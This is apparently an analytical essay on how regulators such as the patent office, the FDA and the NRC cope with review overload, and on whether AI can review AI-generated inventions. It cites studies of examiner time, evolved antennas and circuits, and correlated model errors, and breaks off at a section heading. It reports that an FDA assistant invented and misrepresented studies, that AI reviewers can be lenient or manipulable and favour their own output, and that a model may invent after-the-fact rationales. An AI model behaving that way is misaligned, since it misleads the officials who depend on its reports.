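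Rival reviewers make things worse if the applicant can choose between them, so a rival helps only if the applicant cannot avoid it. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, and they competed by selling cheap reports with the results the factories wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding about credit ratings. The ratings of an agency paid by the companies it rated diverged further from those of an agency paid by investors when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

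### What in-house experts change

An agency with its own experts depends less on the applicant's account, which is why NIST's outside committee wanted it to hire more cryptographers. German supervisors with enough modellers could have compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower, as Behn and colleagues did. That comparison required access to every bank's figures and someone with the time to match them up by borrower, but not a better theory of default than the banks had.

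But the industry also wants to hire people who can do such work, and many of them trained there. An agency that recruits them learns how companies present their figures, but may also adopt the industry's idea of an acceptable risk. Recruiting elsewhere doesn't remove the influence of future jobs. The patent office hires most of its examiners straight from university, and they still favoured the firms they might join. Better pay and a longer career inside the agency may help more, since the examiners who stayed showed no special favour to firms near their old universities. Those examiners may have differed in other ways, though, and officials who stay for decades have more time to get used to an industry's habits.

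Hiring reviewers from more than one profession should make a shared outlook less likely. When the FDA reviewed Aduhelm, its neurology office worked most closely with Biogen, while the objections came from its statisticians, who were trained to distrust a result that appears in one trial but not in another of the same design. So the FDA already had the expertise it needed, but its statisticians could only advise against approval, not prevent it. More statisticians with no more authority would probably have lost the same argument.

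## What reviewer time buys, and whether AI can supply it

The FDA's statisticians had time to work out what was wrong with the Aduhelm trials, but many reviewers have far less. A US patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, spread over two or three years. Those hours cover reading the application, searching for earlier inventions, writing objections, answering the applicant's replies and often talking to the applicant's lawyer. Because the patent office sets the hours by a formula, two law professors, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, have been able to measure what happens when a reviewer gets less time.

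### Promotions that cut an examiner's hours

The formula depends on the technology and on the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the time allowed for an application by 10% to 15%, because the office expects better examiners to work faster. For an invention in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at the lowest grade studied gets 45.1 hours and one at the highest gets 23.4.

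American law presumes that an applicant deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant it. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, therefore expected examiners to grant more after a promotion, which gives them less time per application. They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications completed between 2002 and 2012. Applications are assigned almost at random, so promoted examiners probably didn't get better ones. The study also compared examiners with themselves at a lower grade, so the results can't come from lenient people winning more promotions.

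After almost every promotion, examiners contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents listed on the patents they granted, which suggests that they were searching less. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the longest, relative to other kinds. An examiner can show that an invention isn't new by finding one document that describes it, but showing that it was obvious usually means finding several partial matches and explaining why a skilled person would have combined them. After allowing for years of experience, an examiner's grant rate was nearly 8 percentage points higher at the highest grade than at the lowest.

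Neither the higher pay that comes with promotion nor the freedom from a superior's checks at the upper grades seems to explain why promoted examiners grant more. Grant rates don't jump when examiners get a pay rise within a grade, but they do increase after early promotions, which bring no extra authority. Long experience eventually has the opposite effect. After nine years or more at the top grade, examiners' grant rate was 8 percentage points lower than when they arrived there, and they made more obviousness rejections, perhaps because they had gradually learned to find grounds for rejection in less time.

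This doesn't prove that the extra patents were bad, since hurried examiners may just have stopped raising weak objections. Better evidence comes from *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019), which looked at US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The foreign offices were about 7 percentage points less likely to allow an invention if it had been approved by a top-grade American examiner, who gets less time per application, than by a lowest-grade one. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where academics review legal scholarship, applicants rejected by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal than others. So time pressure at the patent office seems to cause mostly false approvals, as one would expect where a reviewer with no objection has to approve. At a drug regulator, the applicant has to prove its case, so an overworked reviewer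 might just as easily delay a good drug.

The most informative results concern drugs. A company usually patents a drug's active ingredient first and later adds "secondary" patents on features such as the dose, which can keep cheaper copies off the market for longer. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) found that promotion, which leaves an examiner less time per application, lowered the share of the examiner's secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed by about 10 percentage points. Promotion did not have this effect on patents for active ingredients, where examiners can search for a specific chemical structure. The effect was also weaker when the American examiner may have had access to the European office's search report on the same invention. When the US office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010, the quality of secondary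 patents improved. Time seems to matter most when the search is open-ended, and a good search by somebody else can replace some of it.

### Whether more hours would pay for themselves

Mark Lemley, another law professor, thinks the patent office is right to skimp on review. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), he estimated that at most 2% of patents ever lead to a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2% reach trial. Owners never license most of the others. When a court rules on whether a patent is valid, it strikes the patent down 46% of the time. Lemley accepted that the office makes many mistakes, but argued that most of them are harmless and that it is cheaper to let courts look hard at the few patents that turn out to matter.

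The argument depends on quantities that Lemley had to guess. He assumed that doubling examiners' hours would lead to 10% fewer patents and cut the cost of litigation by 10%. Frakes and Wasserman used the effects of promotion to estimate 27% and 44%. Their figures for a year of doubled hours are:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cost of the extra examiner time | 660 |
| Saving from fewer lawsuits | 491 |
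| Saving from fewer challenges inside the patent office | 112 |
| Saving on applicants' lawyers | 301 |

The savings total $904 million, well above the $660 million cost. The table's last line is the weakest, because it assumes that better first reviews would spare applicants about half a round of argument each. Without that line, the savings fall to $603 million, less than the cost. Jotwell also questions whether the cost estimate is too low, given that the office was budgeting nearly $3 billion a year for its patent work. However, the table leaves out the harm bad patents do to everybody except litigants, such as raising prices and keeping competitors out. Counting that harm would probably bring the savings back above the cost, though nobody has a good estimate of it for patents in general.

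Doubling the hours goes less far beyond the data than it seems, because top-grade examiners do 59% of the reviews, and doubling their time would give them only about as much as beginners get now.

Frakes and Wasserman could estimate some of the missing benefit for drugs. They calculated that giving examiners 50% more time for one year's worth of secondary applications would bring cheaper copies to market a combined 16.9 years sooner, and that consumers would gain far more than the examiners' time would cost. Companies might develop fewer new drugs if they expected to lose their monopolies earlier, and the study does not settle how much that would harm patients.

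Lemley's reasoning works for patents because a court can cancel a bad one after it starts to matter, and in the meantime the victims mostly lose money. It applies poorly to airliners, because rational ignorance is safe only if a second check comes before the serious harm. But Lemley makes a good argument for giving some applications more review time than others. Secondary drug patents are obvious candidates for more time, since an examiner can recognise one on sight and a single one can delay competition for years.

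The office could also free up examiners' time without hiring anyone. According to Lemley, it can never permanently reject an invention because the applicant can always file again, and such continuing applications made up 28.4% of the total in the 1990s. In *Decreasing the Patent Office's incentives to grant invalid patents*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) proposed limiting repeat applications as well as giving examiners more time.

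### A backlog and the arithmetic behind it

The office has recently gone in the opposite direction. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that applications waiting for a first decision reached about 838,000 in January 2025. The office set a goal of fewer than 599,000. It required examiners to review more applications, reduced their training and expanded their use of AI search tools. In April 2026 the office announced that it was issuing more first decisions than it received new applications, for the first time in nearly a decade (USPTO, 2026). By August the backlog was down to about 756,000.

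That is progress, but the average wait for a final decision rose by 11% over the same period. The backlog counts only applications that nobody has looked at yet, so an office can shrink it by starting more cases and still take longer to finish them. Examiner attrition also rose, from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025, and was still 7.6% over the year to August 2026. At the average pace since January 2025, the office would reach its goal in about three more years, but GAO thinks it is unlikely to do so before 2031 unless it keeps more of its examiners. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload could be driving people out. The union has an interest in saying so, but the workload probably contributes.

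An invented example shows how little room such an office has. It has 12 million examiner hours a year and spends 20 on each application, so it can handle

12,000,000 ÷ 20 = 600,000 applications.

If AI makes applications cheaper to write and filings rise by 30%, to 780,000, the office can keep its standards and let the backlog grow by 180,000 a year. Or it can keep up with filings by cutting the time for each application to

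12,000,000 ÷ 780,000 ≈ 15.4 hours.

That is a 23% cut, roughly the share of time a real examiner loses over two promotions, and it would also apply to examiners who had not been promoted.

The other option is to hire more examiners. The real office had 8,944 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), so 30% more would mean about 2,700 recruits. It would also have to replace the roughly 680 examiners who leave each year at the current rate of attrition. Recruits start at the lower grades, where the office allows nearly twice as many hours per application as it does for its most senior examiners.

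### Capping applications, losing staff and setting deadlines

In the example, the office can change only the number of applications, the number of hours and the time it spends on each application. Three American institutions have each recently changed one of these.

arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, tried to reduce the number of applications. Its moderators check papers only lightly, but monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October it limited each person to two new papers a month, which it described as a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions went up anyway, to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported. A limit on each person does nothing about the number of people, and few scientists were posting three papers a month to begin with. It has the advantage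 that moderators can apply it without judging anything, and the matching drawback that it stops a productive mathematician's third good paper as firmly as somebody's third piece of machine-written filler.

At the FDA, the hours available for review shrank. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. It said the cuts would fall mainly on administration and would spare the people who review drugs and devices. Such cuts are more a cause of overload than a response to it. Reviewers who keep their jobs still lose some time, because without support staff they are likely to have to arrange meetings and find documents themselves.

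In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to adopt rules requiring it to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on keeping an existing one running within a year. The clock can stop only if the applicant is at fault. If the commission overruns, a cap limits the hourly fees it can charge. Such a deadline is useful if applications have been waiting unread, but if reviewers have been using the time, they will have to examine less. The British inspectors needed 19 months to settle a single issue about the EPR's control systems, partly because the companies were slow.

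The FDA's deadlines for drug reviews came with new fees that paid for more reviewers, whereas the reactor order could take fees away. The consequence of missing a deadline matters at least as much. If Frances Kelsey had missed her sixty-day limit, thalidomide could have gone on sale by default. The reactor order requires a decision but doesn't make approval automatic when the deadline passes, so the commission can still reject an application if it lacks the evidence to approve it.

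### "The Verification Bottleneck"

These responses treat overload as a problem of volume. Peter Achim, an economist at the University of York, argues that when papers are easier to produce, reviewers also find it harder to tell which ones deserve their time. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models scientific journals with researchers, an editor and volunteer reviewers. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious a paper is and uses that to decide how closely reviewers should examine it. Reviewers give more time when they expect to establish something worth knowing.

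An editor who uses a paper's ambition to decide whether it deserves close review can be misled once AI speeds up the work. In a hypothetical case, an ambitious paper takes a strong researcher 2 weeks and a weak one 10. A close review is worth 6 weeks of work to the strong researcher but only 3 to the weak one, whose results are less likely to survive it. Only the strong researcher writes the ambitious paper, so the editor can safely send every ambitious paper for close review. If AI then makes the work five times faster, the paper takes the strong researcher 0.4 weeks and the weak one 2. Both now find it worth writing, so the editor can no longer use ambition to tell strong researchers from weak ones.

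The editor could demand papers five times as ambitious, which would bring the costs back to 2 and 10, but reviewers would have to assess the extra material. Achim proves that keeping the groups apart in this way eventually takes more reviewer time than any fixed supply can provide. The editor then has to separate them less sharply, and more of the reviewers' attention goes to weak papers. Reviewers notice that their effort achieves less, so they offer less of it. Past a certain point, lowering the costs of research further stops increasing verified knowledge and may reduce it, even though the editor is doing the best job possible.

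The result depends on quality being hidden. If the editor could see it, the same fall in costs would never reduce verified knowledge in the model and could increase it. Anything that gives the editor better information early on therefore helps, as do tools that make reviewing faster. A submission fee can help too. In the example, a fee worth 2 weeks of work would put off the weak researcher, who stands to gain only 1, and leave the strong one well ahead. (It would also put off a strong researcher with no money, whom the model leaves out.)

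The evidence is better for the first half of the mechanism, the failure of writing as a signal, than for the second, the withdrawal of reviewers. Achim cites a study by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues in which more sophisticated writing went with a better chance of publication for papers written without AI and a worse chance for papers written with it, much as the model predicts. To show that reviewers are withdrawing, Achim cites data from one large submission system, where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled, so the number of reviews stayed about the same, and reviewers may be as willing as before but getting more requests. Achim notes that acceptance rates don't measure total capacity.

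The model also fits some gatekeepers better than others. AI can make a patent application much cheaper to write, and the patent office has little to judge it by except what the applicant wrote. A drug company still has to give its drug to hundreds of patients for a year, so seeking approval for a bad drug remains expensive.

### AI tools in the hands of officials

If inventors can produce more with AI, reviewers might use it to keep up. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, thinks examiners with AI agents could finish a review within a year because they could "pick up the phone and have conversations".

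The research on drug patents gives this hope some support. If a European search report makes up for part of an American examiner's missing time, a good machine search might do the same. But the office expanded its AI search tools while it was reducing examiners' training, and an examiner needs to know a field to notice what a search has missed. GAO (2025) also found that the office did not track whether its earlier changes for examiners had made a difference. The office could test a new tool at very little cost by giving it to a random half of its examiners and later comparing both groups' patents with the European decisions.

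In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects. A month later CNN reported that employees had caught it inventing studies and misrepresenting real ones. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that staff didn't have to use it. The employees were mostly anonymous and models have improved a great deal since, so the episode is weak evidence of how often such a tool would make things up today. Invented studies are also less worrying than omissions, because a reviewer who looks for an invented study will find that it doesn't exist, but has nothing to look up if the tool overlooks a real study that found liver damage.

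Checking AI output uses up some of the time AI saves. Achim cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

### Models as judges of research

An AI reviewer that worked alone would save much more time, but it would have to be a good judge. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to June 2026 and concluded that AI can produce research faster than it can show that the research is right. One system wrote complete papers for about $15 each, and another produced 100 papers in 228 hours. AI reviews could be coherent but too lenient, or easy for an author to manipulate. The survey found AI most reliable on structured tasks whose results can be checked by something outside the model. It was least reliable on questions of novelty and scientific judgement, which are much of what a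 patent examiner or journal reviewer has to decide.

In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a direct test of such judgement. They gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time, and chance would give 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% range around the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance, though it was very probably worse than a person.

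Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A score a little under half may be bad luck, but the results showed no sign of the improvement that the same generation of models had shown in mathematics, where Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month. However, the right answers in *TASTE* are experts' opinions, so a model would also lose points for being right where the experts were wrong. Nobody will know whether that happened until somebody carries out the proposals and sees which were worth doing.

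Epoch AI, a research group, reported further weaknesses in November 2026, after trying six recent models on tasks from its own work and having staff grade the results by hand. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by humans. If an inventor and a patent examiner both used the same model, the examiner's copy might favour the application because it was written in that model's style.

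### People who judge with AI's help

Experiments in which a person keeps the decision have gone better. A randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden enrolled about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, AI scored the scans first, and most then went to a single radiologist. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the radiologists' reading by 44%.

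This is close to the best evidence we could have that AI can both save reviewers time and improve their verdicts. But screening is an unusually favourable case. Radiologists look for the same disease in the same kind of picture thousands of times, and biopsies and later diagnoses show whether they were right, so developers had plenty of reliable answers to train on. Someone reviewing a new type of reactor has no comparable record of similar cases with known outcomes.

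A closer parallel to reviewing inventions is a 2025 experiment at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Nitya Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose reviews of submitted papers and had an AI system privately send the reviewers comments on them, for instance pointing out criticisms too vague for the authors to act on. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The experiment shows that AI can get reviewers to explain themselves better, but not whether it makes them better at telling good papers from bad.

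Help of this kind may also weaken the skill it supports. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or workload may have changed over the same months. If the effect is real, an agency that relies on AI to find problems may slowly lose the people who could tell when the AI has missed one. Patent examiners seem to get better at finding objections the longer they do it, which is a reason to worry about taking that practice away.

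### Mistakes that the inventor and the reviewer share

An AI reviewer can be accurate on average and still miss the mistakes that an AI inventor tends to make. Suppose a model produces 1,000 designs, 100 of which have a serious flaw, and an AI reviewer normally catches 90% of such flaws. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the inventor's, it misses 10 flawed designs. But if half of the flaws come from an error that both models share, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and 5 of the other 50, for a total of 55. Tests on human-made flaws would still show that it catches 90%.

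Running the AI reviewer again hardly helps. Even if the second run catches 90% of the 5 ordinary flaws that remain, about 50 flawed designs still get through. An engineer who catches only half of all flaws is a much worse reviewer than the AI, but would be far more useful as the second reviewer, cutting the 55 to about 28, because the engineer misses different flaws.

The size of the shared portion therefore matters more than the reviewer's overall score. Catalini and colleagues had to assume a penalty for it in their model of the economy, but researchers have begun to measure it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared many models on the same questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and the models were guessing, the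 rate would be a third. Knight and Leveson's programmers shared mistakes too, but people don't all learn from largely the same enormous collection of text, as models do.

Reviewing one company's inventions with another company's model may reduce shared errors but not eliminate them. In Kim's study, models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The models that an agency would most want as reviewers may therefore be the least likely to disagree with the inventor. Proof checkers and clinical trials avoid this problem because their results don't depend on either model's judgment.

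## What reviewing AI-generated inventions would take

Measurement was an effective way to vet machine-made designs long before today's AI models. In March 2006, NASA launched Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites, with an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The program generated random wire shapes, scored each one in a simulator, varied the best ones and repeated the process.

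### An antenna with written requirements

NASA could judge the evolved antenna because it had first written down its requirements. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists them. The antenna had to fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, weigh less than 165 grams and work at two radio frequencies. Between 40 and 80 degrees from straight up, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in every direction. A university laboratory designed a competing antenna by conventional methods.

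To allow for manufacturing errors, the program scored each candidate several times, with small random errors in the wire's angles and thickness, and counted only the worst score. The winner had four branching arms, in a shape that expert designers "would likely not produce". Engineers built it and measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. The antenna reflected slightly too much power, but the team blamed the test equipment, predicted that a proper connection would fix the problem, and called the antenna fully compliant. They may well have been right, but a stricter reviewer would have asked for another measurement.

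During the flight-qualification tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the satellites also had to send signals straight up, where the four-armed antenna sent almost none. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how the team changed the scoring rule, ran the program again and had a new single-armed antenna within a month. It passed its chamber test and flew, and nobody had to explain the bends in the wire. On a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency and a pair of the laboratory's antennas 38%, though the laboratory had aimed for a different pattern of coverage.

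### A circuit tuned to its own chip

Ten years earlier, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had run an evolutionary search on a real chip instead of a simulator, using a type of chip that a computer can rewire in an instant. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes his search for a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. The circuits could use 100 of the chip's cells but had no clock to time the tones. The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 circuits each.

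The final circuit performed its task with 32 cells. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. He suspected they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or stray electromagnetic effects, which a human designer would have tried to prevent.

The circuit worked perfectly only within the ten-degree temperature range the chip had been through during the search. Thompson warmed it with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, and both times the output became unsteady. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also did worse on other chips of the same type.

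A reviewer who tested this circuit on its original chip, in the same room, would have found nothing wrong. Thompson planned to score future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and voltages. A reviewer who knows that chips and operating conditions vary could use the same test without understanding how the circuit works.

Engineers who later probed the circuit never fully explained how it times the tones, but they found that it returns to a fixed state in every cycle of the input. It is therefore very unlikely to fail suddenly after months of working well. A buyer would care more about that reliability than about the missing explanation.

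### Radio chips that look random

Engineers at Princeton have combined such searches with deep learning to design radio chips. They start from the performance they want and work backwards to a layout (Princeton University, 2025). The metal parts that guide the signal are grids of small tiles, rather like QR codes. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the work, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

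The researchers had a few of the designs made and found that they worked. Measurement can show whether a chip meets its specification, as it did for the antenna, but it doesn't help much with repairs. Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that engineers have no established way to find out why such a design has failed or why its performance has shifted after manufacture.

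Zhou and Sengupta therefore asked a language model to explain the layouts. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the tile grids as text, with no calculator or simulator, and asked for an equivalent circuit, a diagram of standard components that should behave the same way. The model identified the connections correctly in all 22 layouts. On the designed layouts, its estimates of the frequencies of features were about 16% too low, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs made for 40 gigahertz. It then tried to repair seven designs that missed their specifications, changing at most 12 of 324 tiles and seeing the results of five simulations for each. It improved all seven and brought five within specification.

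Such an explanation is useful because anyone can simulate the proposed circuit and check whether it behaves like the layout. But it doesn't show why the search produced that layout. Zhou and Sengupta also included five random layouts and told the model that an evolutionary algorithm had placed the tiles. The model's predictions were more accurate for these than for the real designs, though nobody had designed the random layouts to do anything. A correct account of what a part does is therefore no evidence of what its designer was trying to do.

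The experiment covered small, flat structures with well-understood physics. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes newer designs that use several layers of metal. These designs will probably be harder to interpret.

### What changes with an AI inventor

When the British inspectors doubted the EPR's control systems, they could write to the engineers responsible. A company that gets its design from an AI model may have no engineer who can answer such questions. The reviewer can question the model instead, but it may make up a plausible reason after the design is done, so the reviewer should ask it for predictions and test them.

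Reviewers might know more about how an AI arrived at an invention than about how a human did, because a company can save everything the model wrote along the way. In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) wants scientific papers to include such a record, with the model's version, the instructions people gave it and the decisions they made.

Delegation also becomes harder to justify. The FAA trusts particular engineers at Boeing because of their earlier work, but a company may replace its AI model after a few months. *AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2023) nevertheless suggests a similar arrangement for patents. A company could ask the patent office to certify its "invention machine". The office would then presume that the machine's inventions deserved patents, examine some at random, and recheck the machine after any major change.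 If the office examined 300 of 10,000 inventions and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were bad. That could still mean almost 100 bad patents, which may be tolerable because courts can cancel them, but the same error rate would be unacceptable for airliners.

Some AI-generated inventions will also have no close predecessors whose service history could guide reviewers. Many will, however, including rentosertib, a drug designed with AI software that blocks an enzyme, as many older drugs do.

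The volume of applications is a more familiar problem. In the 1990s, after new machines had made DNA easier to read, companies flooded the US patent office with applications for short gene fragments. De Rassenfosse and colleagues recount the office's estimate that one examiner would need more than 90 years to review them all, at a cost of over $20 million. The office considered making applicants do more of the searching themselves. It also successfully pressed for a stricter test of usefulness that required applicants to describe what the gene did, which still took work to find out.

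### What stays the same, with one precaution

Institutions don't need a new science of evaluation to review AI-generated inventions. Drug trials, proof checkers and the radio chambers used to measure antennas work the same way whether a person or an AI produced the invention.

Reviewers need to keep some tests away from the designer. Suppose a search tries a million designs, all of them bad, in a simulator that wrongly passes one bad design in 100,000. About ten will pass, and the company will submit those ten. If reviewers run the same simulator, it will pass them again. If a human team tried twenty bad designs, the chance of even one false pass would be only about 1 in 5,000. The Goddard chamber was a good check on the evolved antenna because the program that designed the antenna had never used the chamber.

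### Sorting inventions by how people can check them

Some inventions have a complete specification. For an AI-written routine that sorts a bank's payment records by date, the specification must require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same records as the input. (Without the second condition, a routine that deleted everything would pass.) Two or three people who understand both payments and formal statements could probably review the routine in a few days. They would need the proof, the program that the bank will actually run, and their own computer to recheck the proof. Their most useful power would be to set the specification before the company submits a proof. They would spend most of their time looking for what the specification had left out, such as a limit on how long the routine may take.

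Other inventions have effects that people can measure on a small scale and undo if necessary. A radio chip for household phones is one example. Half a dozen engineers with a measurement chamber could test it at high and low temperatures in a few weeks. They should choose the chips themselves from several production batches, because the company may send its best ones. They also need the power to order a recall. But how the chip is used matters as much as the chip itself, because a failure that would only require replacing a household phone could kill someone if it happened in a pacemaker.

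The hardest inventions to review are those that might do rare, delayed or irreversible harm. Suppose a company has an AI model design a soil bacterium that supplies wheat with nitrogen, so that farmers need less fertiliser. The bacterium would multiply and spread by itself, so nobody could recall it. Reviewing it would take microbiologists, ecologists and statisticians. They would need live samples, the design records and the results of the company's failed experiments. They would also need years of trials in isolated plots, the power to refuse approval while a study is missing, and money to monitor the bacterium after release.

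A designer can sometimes make an invention easier to review. If the bacterium died without a nutrient that farmers had to supply, its release would be much easier to reverse. Reviewers would still have to check that it could not evolve to survive without the nutrient.

### The cost of reviewing one bacterium

The following costs are hypothetical and are meant to show which ones matter. The patent office's figures for gene fragments work out to roughly $220,000 per examiner per year, not adjusted for inflation, so $300,000 for a specialist today is not excessive.

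| Work | Assumption | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 8 specialists for 3 years at $300,000 a year | 7.2 |
| Repeating the company's laboratory tests | One outside laboratory | 4.0 |
| Isolated trial plots | 6 sites for 3 years at $500,000 a year | 9.0 |
| Watching for harm after release | 10 years at $1 million a year | 10.0 |
| Total | | 30.2 |

Suppose also that a good strain would be worth $100 million a year to farmers and everyone else. A three-year wait would then cost $300 million, about ten times the cost of the review.

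The review is worthwhile if it prevents enough harm to cover both amounts. Suppose a bad strain would do $50 billion of damage and the review would catch half of all bad strains. The chance that a given strain is bad would then have to be at least

330 million ÷ (0.5 × 50 billion) ≈ 1.3%,

or about 1 in 76. Below that, the review would do more harm than good on these figures. Nobody knows the real chance for a new kind of organism, and the answer depends heavily on the $50 billion, which is a guess about a disaster that has never happened. If the damage could be ten times as large, a chance of 1 in 760 would be enough.

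If companies used AI to submit 40 strains a year, fully reviewing them all would take 960 specialists and $1.2 billion a year. The agency could instead have two specialists spend three months on each strain, then fully review only the four with the strongest evidence. That would take 116 specialists and about $127 million a year. But any excellent strains among the other 36 would go undiscovered.

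An agency that can't check every claim should consider more than how doubtful each one seems. In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) suggest ranking checks by a score that rises with the uncertainty and the stakes and falls with the resources a check takes. Suppose one claim has a 50% chance of being wrong, $10 million at stake and a check that takes 100 hours. That is $50,000 at risk for each hour of checking. Another claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, $1 billion at stake and a check that takes 400 hours, which comes to $125,000 an hour. The agency should check the second claim first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

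### Designs built for inspection

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, proposes that scientists publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, mapping its claims and linking each one to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The author makes the map once, so later readers don't have to reconstruct it. If the map takes 20 hours to make and saves each reader three, it has saved more time than it took by the seventh reader. Ma has built a prototype. An AI model could also make a tidy map for a bad paper, but a reviewer could pick one link and check it without reading everything else.

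Engineers could do the same with physical designs. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites a conference paper from that year in which Sengupta's group lets users choose the style of a radio amplifier, from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive". A reviewer could ask for a classical design where failure would be dangerous and accept a non-intuitive one in a household phone.

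A rule that people must be able to follow every part of a design would sacrifice performance, because it would exclude some of the best antennas and chips. It would also exclude lithium. A better rule would require simplicity only where testing is not enough to judge the design, as with the one-way signals from the EPR's protection system.

### Staged release, insurance and liability

Staged release, starting with a few users and adding more over time, works for harms that appear quickly. If the number of users doubles every three months and the harm takes two years to appear, there will be 256 times as many users by the time the first ones fall ill. Each stage therefore has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, and someone has to estimate that time in advance. A bacterium that spreads by itself may keep spreading after its first release outside a sealed site, whether or not reviewers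 approve another stage.

Liability gives companies a reason to find faults that a regulator would miss, because they must pay for the damage. It also needs far fewer officials than regulation does. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $50 billion of damage, so it would bear at most 2% of the loss. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer might demand tests before offering cover. Insurers are good at pricing risks with a long record of claims, such as house fires, but they have much less data on a new kind of organism. Liability is most useful for inventions like the radio chip, whose failures are frequent enough for insurers to estimate the risk and small enough for companies to pay for.

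### Public laboratories and reviewing models

A public testing laboratory could give small agencies access to equipment and specialists they could not afford alone. It could also keep tests that no designer had seen. How the laboratory is paid matters, as the auditors in Gujarat showed. Lovén argues that the certified should not pay the certifier, and that somebody should regularly audit the certifier's accuracy. In one journal issue that Lovén cites, a badge for open data had come to mean that researchers had posted a file, and only one in fourteen articles with the badge could be fully reproduced from the posted data.

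A laboratory's certificate should therefore state which checks its staff performed. Zong and Zhang describe increasingly rigorous checks for research, from reading a paper, to checking one claim, to running the supplied code, to repeating the finding with new evidence. A buyer who sees only the word "verified" can't tell which of these the laboratory did.

AI models could do much of the routine work on the lower steps. As with any AI review, agencies should use more than one model to improve accuracy and reduce the risk of shared mistakes. They may also have to review designs from models better than their own. De Rassenfosse and colleagues doubted that patent offices would get tools as good as those of the most advanced applicants. Agencies can now buy very capable models, but the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released. A law could require a company that invents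 with an unreleased model to let the agency reviewing the invention use it too, although that model would be the most likely to share the inventor's mistakes.

Ma gives another reason why better models won't be enough. Careless or dishonest applicants can keep using cheap models as long as plausible work brings rewards, so improving the best AI inventors does little to reduce the number of bad submissions. This argument is persuasive for models that invent but weaker for models that review, because a cheap and accurate reviewing model would catch careless work whoever submitted it.

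Zong and Zhang argue that people would have to stay involved even then, because somebody must answer for what enters the scientific record. Lovén adds that readers will stop trusting institutions that use too much AI judgment, but concedes that nobody is systematically measuring where that limit lies. The limit may well move, since people already trust autopilots and calculators, which proved reliable in ways that anyone could check.

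### Refusing what nobody can check

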